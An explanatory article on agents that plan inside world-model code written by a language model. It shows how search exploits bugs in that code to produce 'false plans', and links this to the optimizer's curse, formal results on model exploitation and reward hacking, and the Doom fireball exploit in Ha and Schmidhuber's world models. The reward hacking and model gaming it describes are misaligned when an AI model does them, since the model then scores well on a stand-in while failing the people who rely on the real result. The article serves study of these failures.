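# When a planner exploits bugs in the world-model code its own agent wrote

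## What does it mean for an agent to plan inside code it wrote?

Some artificial agents plan by trying out sequences of actions in an internal simulation, then carrying out the sequence with the best simulated result for real. Since 2024, several research groups have built agents in which a language model writes the simulation as an ordinary computer program, usually in Python, based on the agent's own observations. A bug in the program can spoil the plan, and sometimes the plan reaches its goal in the simulation only because of the bug.

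The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a board game or, for a robot, a kitchen. The *state* is the situation at one moment, in enough detail to determine what can happen next. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the state consists of the positions of the player, the boxes and the walls. An *action* is a move the agent can make. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. In a puzzle, the reward is often 1 for solving the level and 0 for anything else. A *transition* is one step of this experience, made up of a state, an action and the state that followed, and most records also include the reward.

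The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an environment by the probability p(x′ | x, u) of arriving in state x′ after taking action u in state x. If the environment is deterministic, meaning chance plays no part, this reduces to a function, s′ = T(s, a), which takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Most code-writing agents so far assume a deterministic environment, but *CASSANDRA* (2026) also models chance.

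An agent can learn to behave well by trial and error alone, without any representation of T, which is called model-free learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward from a given state and action. A *planner*, a search procedure, then tries action sequences inside the world model and returns the best one it finds. These simulated actions use only computing time. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) points out that a real action may change the state irreversibly or lower the final score.

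### The loop: write, check, plan, act

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a language model can supply a world model. The language model can predict each step itself, with one pass through the network per step, or it can write a program that makes the predictions without it. Such a program is called a *synthesized world model*. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler et al., 2024) independently described the basic loop that later systems build on.

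The agent starts by acting more or less at random and stores every transition in a list called a replay buffer. Dainese and colleagues use a fixed record instead of collecting data live, in most cases ten playthroughs for each environment. Half of these amount to random play, and the other half are better but still imperfect.

The language model then reads some of these transitions, often together with a description of the environment, and writes two functions. One predicts the next state and the other the reward. A transition function for a Sokoban level with a single box might look like this:

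```python
def transition(state, action):
    player, box = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    cell = (player[0] + dx, player[1] + dy)
    if cell == box:                 # push the box one cell along
        return cell, (box[0] + dx, box[1] + dy)
    if cell in WALLS:               # a wall stops the player
        return player, box
    return cell, box
```

MOVES maps each direction to a change in coordinates, such as "right" to (1, 0), and WALLS is the set of wall cells. The reward function returns 1 if the box is on the goal square and 0 otherwise. The function contains a bug, discussed below.

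Real examples are longer, reaching more than 250 lines for the household tasks in WorldCoder, and some have more parts. Much of the work from 2026 uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without rules or instructions and count every action against the player. The player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. For these games, *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) requires four functions: one to build a starting state from the first screen, one to advance that state under an action, one to draw the state as a screen, and one to classify it as ongoing, level complete or game over. The drawing function is needed because the agent can check its predictions only against the screen.

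Next comes the *replay check*, which runs the code on the recorded transitions and tests whether it reproduces each of them. Write T̂ and R̂ for the code's versions of the transition and reward functions. The code passes if, for every recorded state s, action a, reward r and next state s′,

T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) = r.

Systems differ in how they check a program's predictions against what was observed. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) compares only selected fields of the predicted state with the observed one. Dainese and colleagues give the program an accuracy score rather than a pass or fail. Each transition earns one third for a correct next state, one third for a correct reward and one third for correctly predicting whether the episode ended, and the score is the average over transitions. Because some facts, such as a hidden counter, never show on the screen, Lehmann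 and colleagues replay each level's latest attempt from its first frame and carry the modelled state along.

When the code fails on a transition, the system gives that transition to the language model as a *counterexample* to use in repairing the code. Suppose the player is at (1, 0), the box is at (2, 0), and there is a wall at (3, 0). The player tries to move right. In the real game nothing moves, because the wall stops the box and the box stops the player. The function above never checks the cell behind the box, so it puts the player at (2, 0) and the box at (3, 0), inside the wall. The repair prompt in Dainese et al. contains the current code, the input, the true outcome and the predicted one. It asks the language model to explain the difference, find the faulty lines, suggest a fix and then rewrite the whole program. The Sokoban function needs one extra condition that checks the cell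 behind the box.

Courtis and colleagues call this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a term from program synthesis. The agent proposes a program, finds a case the program gets wrong, and proposes another with that case included. The cycle ends when a program passes or the budget of language model calls runs out. If the budget runs out, Dainese and colleagues plan with the best program so far, so the planner sometimes uses code that has already failed a test.

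The planner usually gets code that no recorded transition contradicts. The agent prompt in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) even rules out any pathfinding or planning outside the written model. The planner returns a sequence of actions, which the agent begins to carry out. Every real step adds a transition to the record, and if a step contradicts the code, the system goes back to repairing it. Agents differ in how much of a plan they execute before checking the result. Rodionov's agent compares the predicted screen with the real one after each action and stops at the first difference, a precaution called *step-checked execution* here.

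### What the search needs from the code

Breadth-first search begins at the current state and calls the transition function once for each available action. It discards any states it has already reached and repeats the process from the rest, one move deeper each time, until the reward function returns a positive value. The model must provide a next state for any state and action, a way of telling whether two states are the same, and a reward. The resulting plan is the shortest one in the model. The number of calls grows quickly with depth. With four actions, looking ten moves ahead can take about 1.4 million calls if no state repeats. Some ARC-AGI-3 games accept a click on any of 4,096 cells, which is too many actions for exhaustive search, so Lehmann and colleagues have the written model supply a short list of actions for the planner to try.

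Monte Carlo tree search copes with larger problems by spending its effort unevenly. It keeps a tree of the states it has reached and grows it in rounds. In each round it walks down the tree, and at every fork it takes the action with the highest value of

v + C·√(ln N / (n + 1)),

where v is the estimated value of the action so far, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the fork, and C a constant that sets how much weight little-tried actions get. At the edge of the tree it calls the model for one new state. From there it plays random moves, still in the model, to estimate how promising the state is, and it passes the result back up the branch. Dainese and colleagues ran 25 rounds for each real move, with up to 100 random moves in each, so a single decision could rest on some 2,500 calls to the generated program. Tang and colleagues dropped the random moves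 and scored each new state by how closely its history matched the wording of the goal.

Neither algorithm can reject a state that the function returns. Both add it as the next node and continue the search from there. They have no second source to compare it with, and the code gives no estimate of its own reliability. This is harmless for chess or Go, where the programmer copies the rules from the rulebook. A synthesized world model is a guess from limited observations, but the search treats it the same way. Lehmann and colleagues replay a finished plan through the model before marking it as validated, and they note that this shows only that the plan is consistent with the program, not that it is correct on steps the agent has never observed.

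### Rules in code and predictions from weights

The older way to get a world model is to train a neural network on observed transitions. Such a *neural world model* stores its knowledge in its weights, thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions come close to the data. Its predictions vary by degree, so it may place a ball a fraction of a cell too far left or assign a 93 per cent probability to a door opening. Its errors are usually small in familiar situations and grow as situations become less familiar.

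Code gives exact answers. The door opens or it stays shut. A correct rule holds in every state it covers, including states the agent has never visited, and an incorrect one can be completely wrong wherever it applies. The other difference is that a person can read the rules. Anyone who programs can look at the Sokoban function and see that nothing checks the cell behind the box. (Whether people and language models do in fact spot such things in longer programs is an empirical matter.)

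Speed is another reason to use code. Dainese and colleagues found their programs four to six orders of magnitude faster than querying a language model for each prediction, which matters a great deal to a planner that makes thousands of calls per move. Code also needs little data, partly because the language model can already predict fairly well how doors, keys and boxes tend to behave. But it works much better in some environments than others. With GPT-4 Turbo, a strong language model in 2024, the programs Dainese and colleagues generated scored 0.91 on replay accuracy where the agent chose from a short list of actions, and 0.40 where actions were continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. Many of the continuous environments simulate robots or other physical systems, whose dynamics are hard to write down in a page of Python.

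### Plans that work only in the model

Before the counterexample came in, the agent had walked around, bumped into walls and pushed the box across open floor. The Sokoban function reproduced all of this, so it passed the replay check. The player is now at (1, 0), the box at (2, 0), the wall at (3, 0) and the goal at (4, 0), with open floor all around. A legitimate solution takes ten moves: get below the box and push it up, walk around and push it right twice, then walk around again and push it down. Breadth-first search returns a two-move plan, right and right, because it is shorter. In the model, the first push puts the box inside the wall, and the second pushes it out onto the goal while the player follows into the wall. In the real game, the wall blocks the box, so the player stays where it is.

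An action sequence like this, which reaches the goal in the world model but not in the environment, is a *false plan*. It is an example of *model exploitation*, in which optimizing against a wrong model favours behaviour that scores well in the model and badly in the environment. The exploitation is not deliberate, because the planner has no notion of a bug. It looks for reward under the rules it has, and here the faulty rule happens to offer the quickest way to get it.

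The harm a false plan does depends on the environment. In ARC-AGI-3, the score for a completed level is 100 × (h / a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 points instead of 100, so moves wasted on a false plan lower the score sharply. In other environments, an action may be irreversible.

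Planning with a wrong model was a problem before language models existed. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has a section called "When the Model Is Wrong". Writing the model as code changes the form of the errors, and perhaps the remedies, which raises several questions. Why would a search land on a bug if the program is right about nearly every state? What have researchers learned about this problem from neural world models? How, and how often, does a program that passes every test still contain a mistake serious enough to mislead the planner? Does being able to read the code make the mistake easier to find and fix? How can an agent avoid acting on a false plan? Could a model that errs on the optimistic side sometimes be useful, since trying out its plans shows where it is wrong? Some of the answers are provisional, because much of the direct evidence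 comes from 2026 preprints that tested agents on small games.

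## Why does a planner find the mistakes in its own model?

Bad luck only partly explains why the search found the one faulty line in the Sokoban program and returned a two-move plan. A search for the best plan favors plans that the model's mistakes make look better than they are. An example small enough to check by hand shows how.

### A corridor with a locked door

In a simple example, an agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6, and its goal is cell 6. A locked door fills cell 3, and the agent needs a key to pass it. The key lies four cells down a side passage that opens at cell 1. The agent can step one cell or dash two in a straight line. In the real game, a dash needs both cells to be free, so the locked door blocks dashes as well as steps, and the agent stays where it was.

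So far the agent has only wandered about near the start. It has bumped into the door from cell 2, dashed from 0 to 2 and back, and dashed up and down the passage. From this record and a short description of the game, a language model writes the transition function. The part that handles dashes might look like this:

```python
def dash(state, direction):
    (x, y), has_key = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[direction]
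    landing = (x + 2*dx, y + 2*dy)
    if landing not in FLOOR:              # a wall stops the agent
        return state
    if landing == DOOR and not has_key:   # so does the locked door
        return state
    return landing, has_key or landing == KEY
```

The function checks the cell where the dash lands but not the cell it crosses. Every recorded dash was in open space, where this omission makes no difference, so the function reproduces all of them and passes the replay check.

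The shortest plan that works in the real game takes 8 actions. The agent steps to cell 1, dashes twice down the passage to the key and twice back, then dashes to 3, dashes to 5 and steps to 6. Breadth-first search in the written model finds a shorter plan and stops. It expands cell 0 and finds cells 1 and 2. When it expands those, it reaches cell 4, because the model lets a dash from 2 pass the locked door. Another dash from 4 reaches 6, so the search returns three dashes to the right.

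In the real game the first dash works, and the second and third leave the agent at cell 2, in front of the door.

The program mispredicts only one of the 128 possible combinations of state and action in the real game, and the search reached that one within its first 24 calls to the model. The agent can get into 16 states, 6 without the key and 10 with it, not counting the goal, where the level ends. In each state it has 8 possible actions, a step or a dash in any of four directions.

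The planner found the mistake quickly because the missing door check added possible moves. A puzzle can be drawn as a network, with a point for each state and an arrow for each move. Most of a puzzle's rules are prohibitions, and forgetting one adds arrows. Extra arrows can't lengthen the shortest route, and if they shorten it, the new shortest route must use at least one move that the real puzzle forbids. The designer put the door there to force a detour, so a program that doesn't fully enforce the door allows a plan without the detour, and a search for the shortest plan will take it.

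### The selection effect

The same thing happens without any puzzle, as a matter of probability. Suppose the planner considers K candidate plans, and each of them has a probability q of being a false plan. If the plans are independent of one another, the chance that at least one false plan exists among them is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q = 0.001, a person who tries one plan in the model would be fooled one time in a thousand. With the same model, a planner that considers 100 plans has a chance of about 0.095 of meeting a false one. The chance rises to 0.63 at 1,000 plans and about 0.993 at 5,000.

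A false plan does harm only if the planner returns it, so the number of genuine solutions matters too. Suppose that, on average, 5,000 candidates include one plan that really works and five that reach the goal only in the model. A planner that picked at random among those six would pick a false plan about five times in six. This error is most likely on hard problems, which have few genuine solutions. A planner that prefers short plans probably does worse than random, since false plans tend to skip some of the work.

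Treating plans as independent is a simplification, because real plans share transitions. In the corridor, every false plan uses the same dash from 2 to 4, so repairing that one transition makes them all fail. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one false plan exists. In the extreme case, where either all 5,000 plans are false or none are, the chance is q. For code, counting rules may be more sensible. If a program has 30 rules, and each has a 2 per cent chance of containing a mistake that opens a shortcut, the chance of at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 0.45. A larger search does not raise that chance, but it does make the planner more likely to find a shortcut if one exists.

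Decision analysts know a closely related effect. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. An estimate can be highest because the option is good or because the error was in its favour, and choosing the highest selects for both. In the paper's simplest illustration, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse* on an effective altruism forum, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. It grows with the number of options, to about 1.54 for 10 and about 3.24 for 1,000.

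The curse weakens when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaces some miscalculated figures in the original, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73 and then to 0.98. (The original paper had 0.22 in place of 0.54, so the effect lasts longer than it first seemed to.)

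The same thing happens when a planner solves a puzzle, except that the model gives each plan one of only two values, 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Any plan the planner returns has an estimated value of 1, so the expected disappointment is the probability that the plan fails in the real puzzle.

The statisticians' remedy is harder to apply to a synthesized world model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, traces the term to Smith and Winkler's paper of the same title and mentions a similar result that the blogger published independently a year later. Both articles use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one population and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly where the estimate is noisier. This requires some idea of how noisy each estimate is, which a synthesized world model does not provide, so the planner cannot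 tell which plans to discount.

Another reason is that the planner's queries, its *search distribution*, extend towards a goal that the agent has never reached, while the recorded transitions come only from places it has been. In the corridor, those are cells 0 to 2 and the passage. Errors in neural models are also concentrated where data is sparse. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) concludes that hallucination, the prediction of things that would not happen, is inherently a problem of data coverage.

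*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes an older agent, Dyna-Q, that avoids this problem. Dyna-Q keeps its world model in a table, where it records the result of each real step. When it plans, it samples only from state-action pairs it has already tried, so it cannot plan a route through a door it has never opened. A world model written as a program returns a prediction for every state and action, tried or untried. That is the main reason to write one, and it is also how the planner got to cell 4.

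### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

The errors so far have all been *optimistic errors*, in which the model allows or rewards something the environment does not. In a *pessimistic error*, the model forbids or undervalues something the environment allows. A language model can make either kind, but they affect the planner very differently.

Sutton and Barto's chapter shows the difference with two mazes. In the first, the agent learns a short path around the right-hand end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps the experimenters block that path and open a longer one on the left. The agent's table still contains the short path, so its model is now too optimistic. The agent follows its old plan, runs into the barrier, and earns nothing for a while as it wanders behind it. The failed attempts correct the table, and the agent eventually finds the new opening.

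In the second maze, the long path on the left is the only one at first. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shortcut on the right. The model is now too pessimistic, but the agent sees no sign of this because its old plan still works. Two of the three agents tested never found the shortcut. Their models did not contain it, and "the more they planned, the less likely they were to step to the right". Occasional random moves did not help much, since the agent would have needed many of them in a row. The third agent found the shortcut because it received a bonus for retrying actions it had not taken for a long time.

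These agents had correct tables that went out of date, while a synthesized world model is more often wrong from the start, but the asymmetry is the same. Suppose the corridor program has the opposite sort of mistake. It handles the door correctly but allows dashes only along the corridor, not in the side passage. The search then returns a plan of 12 actions: one step to cell 1, four steps down, four steps up, and the usual three moves to the goal. The plan works and every observation matches the prediction. With no counterexample, the agent has no reason to recheck the rule, and it will walk again the next time it meets a side passage.

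With the optimistic bug, an agent that checks each step discovers the mistake on its second action. It can then repair the program, go back for the key and finish after 10 actions. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, with a human baseline of 8 actions, that earns 64 points, while the pessimistic program earns 44. In this game the optimistic error lowers the score less, even though it looks like a failure and the pessimistic error looks like a success. It also wastes actions only once. The comparison would reverse if the door were a pit, because an optimistic error can lead the agent to do something it cannot undo.

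A program may also be so pessimistic that the search finds no plan, for instance if the code never lets the key open the door. This is easier to notice because an agent that assumes the level has a solution can infer that its model is wrong, though not where the error is.

The repair loop has the same imbalance. Its counterexamples come from transitions the agent has carried out, and after the first random phase the agent mostly carries out plans that score well in its model. Optimistic errors that matter therefore get tested sooner or later, one at a time, as each makes some plan look best. Pessimistic errors go untested unless the agent does something that scores poorly in its model, so the errors that survive many rounds of repair are probably mostly pessimistic. Some researchers deliberately use optimistic errors to steer exploration.

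### The usual kinds of bug

Mistakes in these programs take a few recognisable forms. The table gives four examples, not a classification from the research literature. Each row describes a different version of the corridor, with one mistake in an otherwise correct program.

| Kind of bug | In the corridor | What the search returns | What happens in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | A dash ignores the cell it crosses | Three dashes | The agent stops at cell 2 |
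| Omitted rule | Landing on cell 5 sends the agent back to 0, and the code has no such rule | An 8-action plan, through cell 4 or cell 5 | The plan through 5 fails on the seventh action; the plans through 4 work |
| Wrong goal test | The code looks for the agent on a green cell, and the key's cell is green too | The 3-action trip to the key | The agent gets the key and the level goes on |
| Forgotten hidden state | The game allows only five dashes, and the counter is not on the screen | An 8-action plan, which needs six dashes | The sixth dash does nothing |

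A rule with a missing precondition is in the model but lacks one of its conditions, like the Sokoban function that pushed a box without checking what was behind it. An omitted rule is absent altogether, usually because the agent has never triggered it. For example, an agent that has not been past the door cannot have landed on cell 5. Chance can then decide which plan the search returns. In the table, three plans tie at 8 actions, two through cell 4 and one through cell 5, and the search's choice depends on the order in which the program lists the moves. Experiments are needed to measure how much an omitted rule affects results over many games.

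Unlike the other three bugs, the wrong goal test leaves every transition correct, and the fault is in the reward function. It is also the most dangerous of the four for its size, because the planner's whole search is directed at satisfying that one line.

Omitting hidden state is the hardest mistake to repair. The state in the corridor program consists of a position and whether the agent has the key, so the program can't record the number of dashes. Sometimes the omission is visible in the record. If a dash from cell 3 with the key succeeds on one occasion and fails on another, no function of position and key can reproduce both results, and the replay check will fail until the language model adds a variable.

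Each kind of error has a pessimistic counterpart: an unnecessary condition, an invented rule, a goal test that is too strict, or a nonexistent limit. These are presumably just as easy to write, but they get less attention because they do not produce false plans.

### A definition by reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on finite environments, gives these ideas a general form. It defines model exploitation by comparing how two models rank an agent's options. It covers world models in general and doesn't focus on those written as code.

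An option here is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every state, possibly at random with given probabilities. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. Write J(π) for the value of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies and a given task, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

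Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) and J(π) < J(π′).

The model ranks π above π′, but π′ is better in the environment. The definition applies whenever the model ranks any two policies in the set in the wrong order, however accurate its predictions are.

The corridor meets the definition. Let γ be 0.9 and the reward for reaching the goal be 1. In the model, the policy "always dash right" reaches the goal on its third action, so Ĵ = 0.9² = 0.81. The policy that fetches the key reaches it on its eighth, so Ĵ = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. In the environment, the key-fetching policy still has a return of about 0.48, but "always dash right" has a return of 0.

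A model can be wrong without being exploitable. In one of the preprint's examples, Bhamidipaty and colleagues mix a set of transition probabilities with pure chance, 70 per cent to 30. The resulting model is inaccurate everywhere, yet it ranks every policy under comparison as the original does. They call such a pair *equivalent*. They call a model *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, which means it cannot mislead a planner into preferring one policy over another.

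Their main theorem is that any two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. This holds for every set of policies that contains an open subset, which is roughly a region where one can change the policies' action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value in each model. At any policy in the region, each model has a direction in which its value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Making that change and making the opposite change give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, the two directions must coincide everywhere in the region. Because the values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement on a small region forces the same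 ordering on the whole set of policies, which makes the models equivalent.

The theorem still applies if one keeps only policies whose value is within some margin of the best, or only policies that choose one action in each state with a probability of, say, at least 0.99, because both sets contain an open region. In this sense, the reversals are not limited to bad policies that no planner would choose, or to very random ones.

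### Why the guarantee for reward hacking does not carry over

The definition adapts an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent optimizes a stand-in for the reward its designers care about and scores badly on the real one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot gets credit only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it gets credit for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the robot is sometimes indifferent between options the owner ranks but never prefers the one the owner ranks lower.

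In model exploitation, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues define it, the score is right but the rules of the world are wrong; reward hacking is the reverse. A synthesized world model can have either fault because the language model writes both the transition function and the reward function. The wrong goal test in the table is, strictly, reward hacking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that any exploitable pair of transition models yields a hackable pair of rewards, by constructing the second reward function from the two policies whose order was reversed.

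Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a policy set with an open subset, two reward functions are hackable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial. The newer theorem includes this result as a special case, but the two results differ for finite sets. A planner of the kind described here chooses from a finite set, because it looks for a definite sequence of actions rather than probabilities over actions. In the corridor there are 8 possible actions in each of 16 states, which makes 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) deterministic policies, none of which can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount into another.

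On finite sets Skalse and colleagues proved something reassuring. For any true reward function there is always another one, neither trivial nor equivalent to it, that is unhackable. The argument starts from the true reward and changes its numbers gradually until some pair of policies is about to swap places. Just before the swap the two must tie. At that point the altered reward has merged two policies that the true reward distinguishes, and it has reversed nothing. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem needs one more condition, which excludes a degenerate arrangement of policies and is easy to satisfy in practice.)

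This does not work for transition models because of how value is calculated. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and action. Changing the reward function leaves the visit frequencies alone, so one can change the totals fairly freely, but changing the transition model changes the frequencies, which have to obey the constraints of movement from state to state.

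Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a small counterexample with two states, A and B, and two actions. An episode begins in either state with equal probability. The first action gives a reward of 1 in state A, the second gives a reward of 1 in state B, and the other combinations give 0. They compare three policies, one that always takes the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that always takes the first action. With γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 and the second 0 under any transition model. The third is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on the model, so no transition model can change the order of the three.

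Every model ranks the policies in this set correctly, so nothing can go wrong. But the guarantee that there is always a safe model with different rankings fails here, because no model ranks these policies differently. The authors know of no formula for deciding when a finite set is safe from exploitation, and they doubt that a simple one exists.

The loss is smaller than it may sound, because the theorem for rewards shows only that some harmless stand-in exists, not that a particular stand-in is harmless. Still, the more comforting half of the reward-hacking theory does not transfer to world models.

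### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues then relax the definition. Small reversals may not matter, so they set a tolerance ε and call a model ε-exploitable only if the two rankings disagree by more than ε on both sides:

Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′) > ε and J(π′) − J(π) > ε.

In the corridor, the gap is 0.33 in the model and 0.48 in the environment, so the program is ε-exploitable for at least every ε below 0.33.

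Whether this weaker kind of exploitation can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the agent looks. The preprint measures the model's error by δ, the largest *total variation distance* between the model's prediction and the truth over all states and actions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the possible next states. If a door always opens but the model gives it a 93 per cent chance of opening, the distance is 0.07. The distance is 0 when the prediction and the truth agree completely and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

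If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the *safe horizon* is

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. The bound is tight, which means that for any longer horizon there is some pair of models that breaks it. For a tolerance of 1, the most an agent can earn in a single step, the formula gives these values:

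| Largest error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon about ten times longer. The preprint gives a rule of thumb with the same scaling, that the model is safe whenever the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ). The largest reversal this rule allows grows with the square of the horizon, from about 100δ at 10 steps to 10,000δ at 100.

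These are worst-case limits. In two examples with three states and a horizon of 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

### What this means for deterministic code

For a synthesized world model of a deterministic game, the safe horizon is almost useless. The program predicts a single next state, so its distance from the game's actual next state is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Since δ is the largest distance over all transitions, a single wrong transition sets it to 1. The corridor program, which is right in 127 cases out of 128, has the same δ as a program that is wrong in all of them.

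At δ = 1 the formula reduces to H = 1 + ε. With a horizon of 10 steps, the guarantee covers only reversals larger than 9, even though no policy can be worth more than 10. In the corridor, where reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, it covers no reversals. A model written as code is therefore either perfect, and so never exploitable, or has no useful guarantee, while a neural model's guarantee can improve gradually as it trains.

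The case that makes the bound tight suggests why it is so severe. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, one action keeps the agent there, and the other removes it for good. The faulty model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 10, the true model and the faulty one both value one action at 10 and the other at 1, but in opposite order. A program could easily contain this bug, with "left" written for "right", but one recorded use of either action would reveal it. The theorem doesn't use a record of past transitions, so its bound allows for every possible error, including those that a replay check would catch at once, and stays the same for a model that has passed the check.

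The older intuition behind the safe horizon also applies poorly to code. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how planning composes a model's predictions, so that even minor errors can compound until the model is useless. That is a reason to plan only a few steps ahead. In the corridor program, the first prediction is exact, the second is entirely wrong, and the third is correct for a cell the agent isn't in, so there are no minor errors to compound. The false plan takes three actions and the shortest real one takes eight, so a limit of three to seven actions would keep the false plan and exclude the real one.

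A model can also be exploitable by the definition even if its planner never acts on the error. Suppose the corridor's faulty dash took ten actions to set up, so that the false plan took twelve, counting that dash and the last dash to the goal. Breadth-first search would return a genuine 8-action plan, and the agent would succeed. The model would still be exploitable, because it would rank the false plan above a clumsy but genuine plan of fourteen actions. The definition counts every reversal in the set, but a planner acts only on the one at the top of its ranking. Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation about rewards, calling their definition arguably too strict and noting that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In one of the few systematic tests they cite, Pan and colleagues (2022) built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimization led to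 reward hacking in five.

Whether a planner reaches a reversal, where the stand-in reward rises while the true reward falls, depends on how hard it searches. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the two rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as further optimization keeps raising the stand-in. A weak planner may never leave the part of its model that is correct. More computing time lets it find longer and cleverer plans that work in the real environment, but also lets it reach more of the program's untested cases.

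## How do neural world models get exploited, and what is done about it?

Researchers encountered model exploitation in neural world models years before language models started writing simulators, and most of the standard defences date from that time. The best-known case is an agent that learned to play a shooting game inside a neural network's imitation of it.

### The fireball trick

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scenario from the game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 runs is above 750.

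Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, took those numbers and an action and predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It was a recurrent network, so it carried a memory from one step to the next. Both networks learned from 10,000 playthroughs by a player who moved at random. The third part, the controller, was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers that chose an action from the compressed frame and the world model's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber tuned it by artificial evolution, trying many variants and generating new ones from those that survived longest. They did this tuning entirely inside the world model, then moved the finished controller to the real game. This method searches over controllers rather than action sequences, but the selection effect applies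 in the same way.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. The world model had learned the game from pictures of random play and was only roughly right; it couldn't even keep track of the number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the controller could read the world model's memory, which is like letting a player see the internal state of the game engine as well as the screen. This made the model's mistakes easier to exploit.

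Ha and Schmidhuber defended against this by making the model more random. At each step the network predicts a mixture of several bell curves, and the simulation draws the next state from the mixture. Different curves can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. The temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and averaged each one's score over 100 runs of the real game.

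| Temperature τ | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play survives 210 steps on average, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time survived 820. So at the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. With τ at 0.1, the network is almost deterministic and never samples an outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the player does. A controller can therefore get a near-perfect score in the model without learning to dodge.

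Higher temperatures bring the fireballs back. They also spoil tricks, which rely on the model responding to a certain movement in a certain way, because a noisy model's responses vary.

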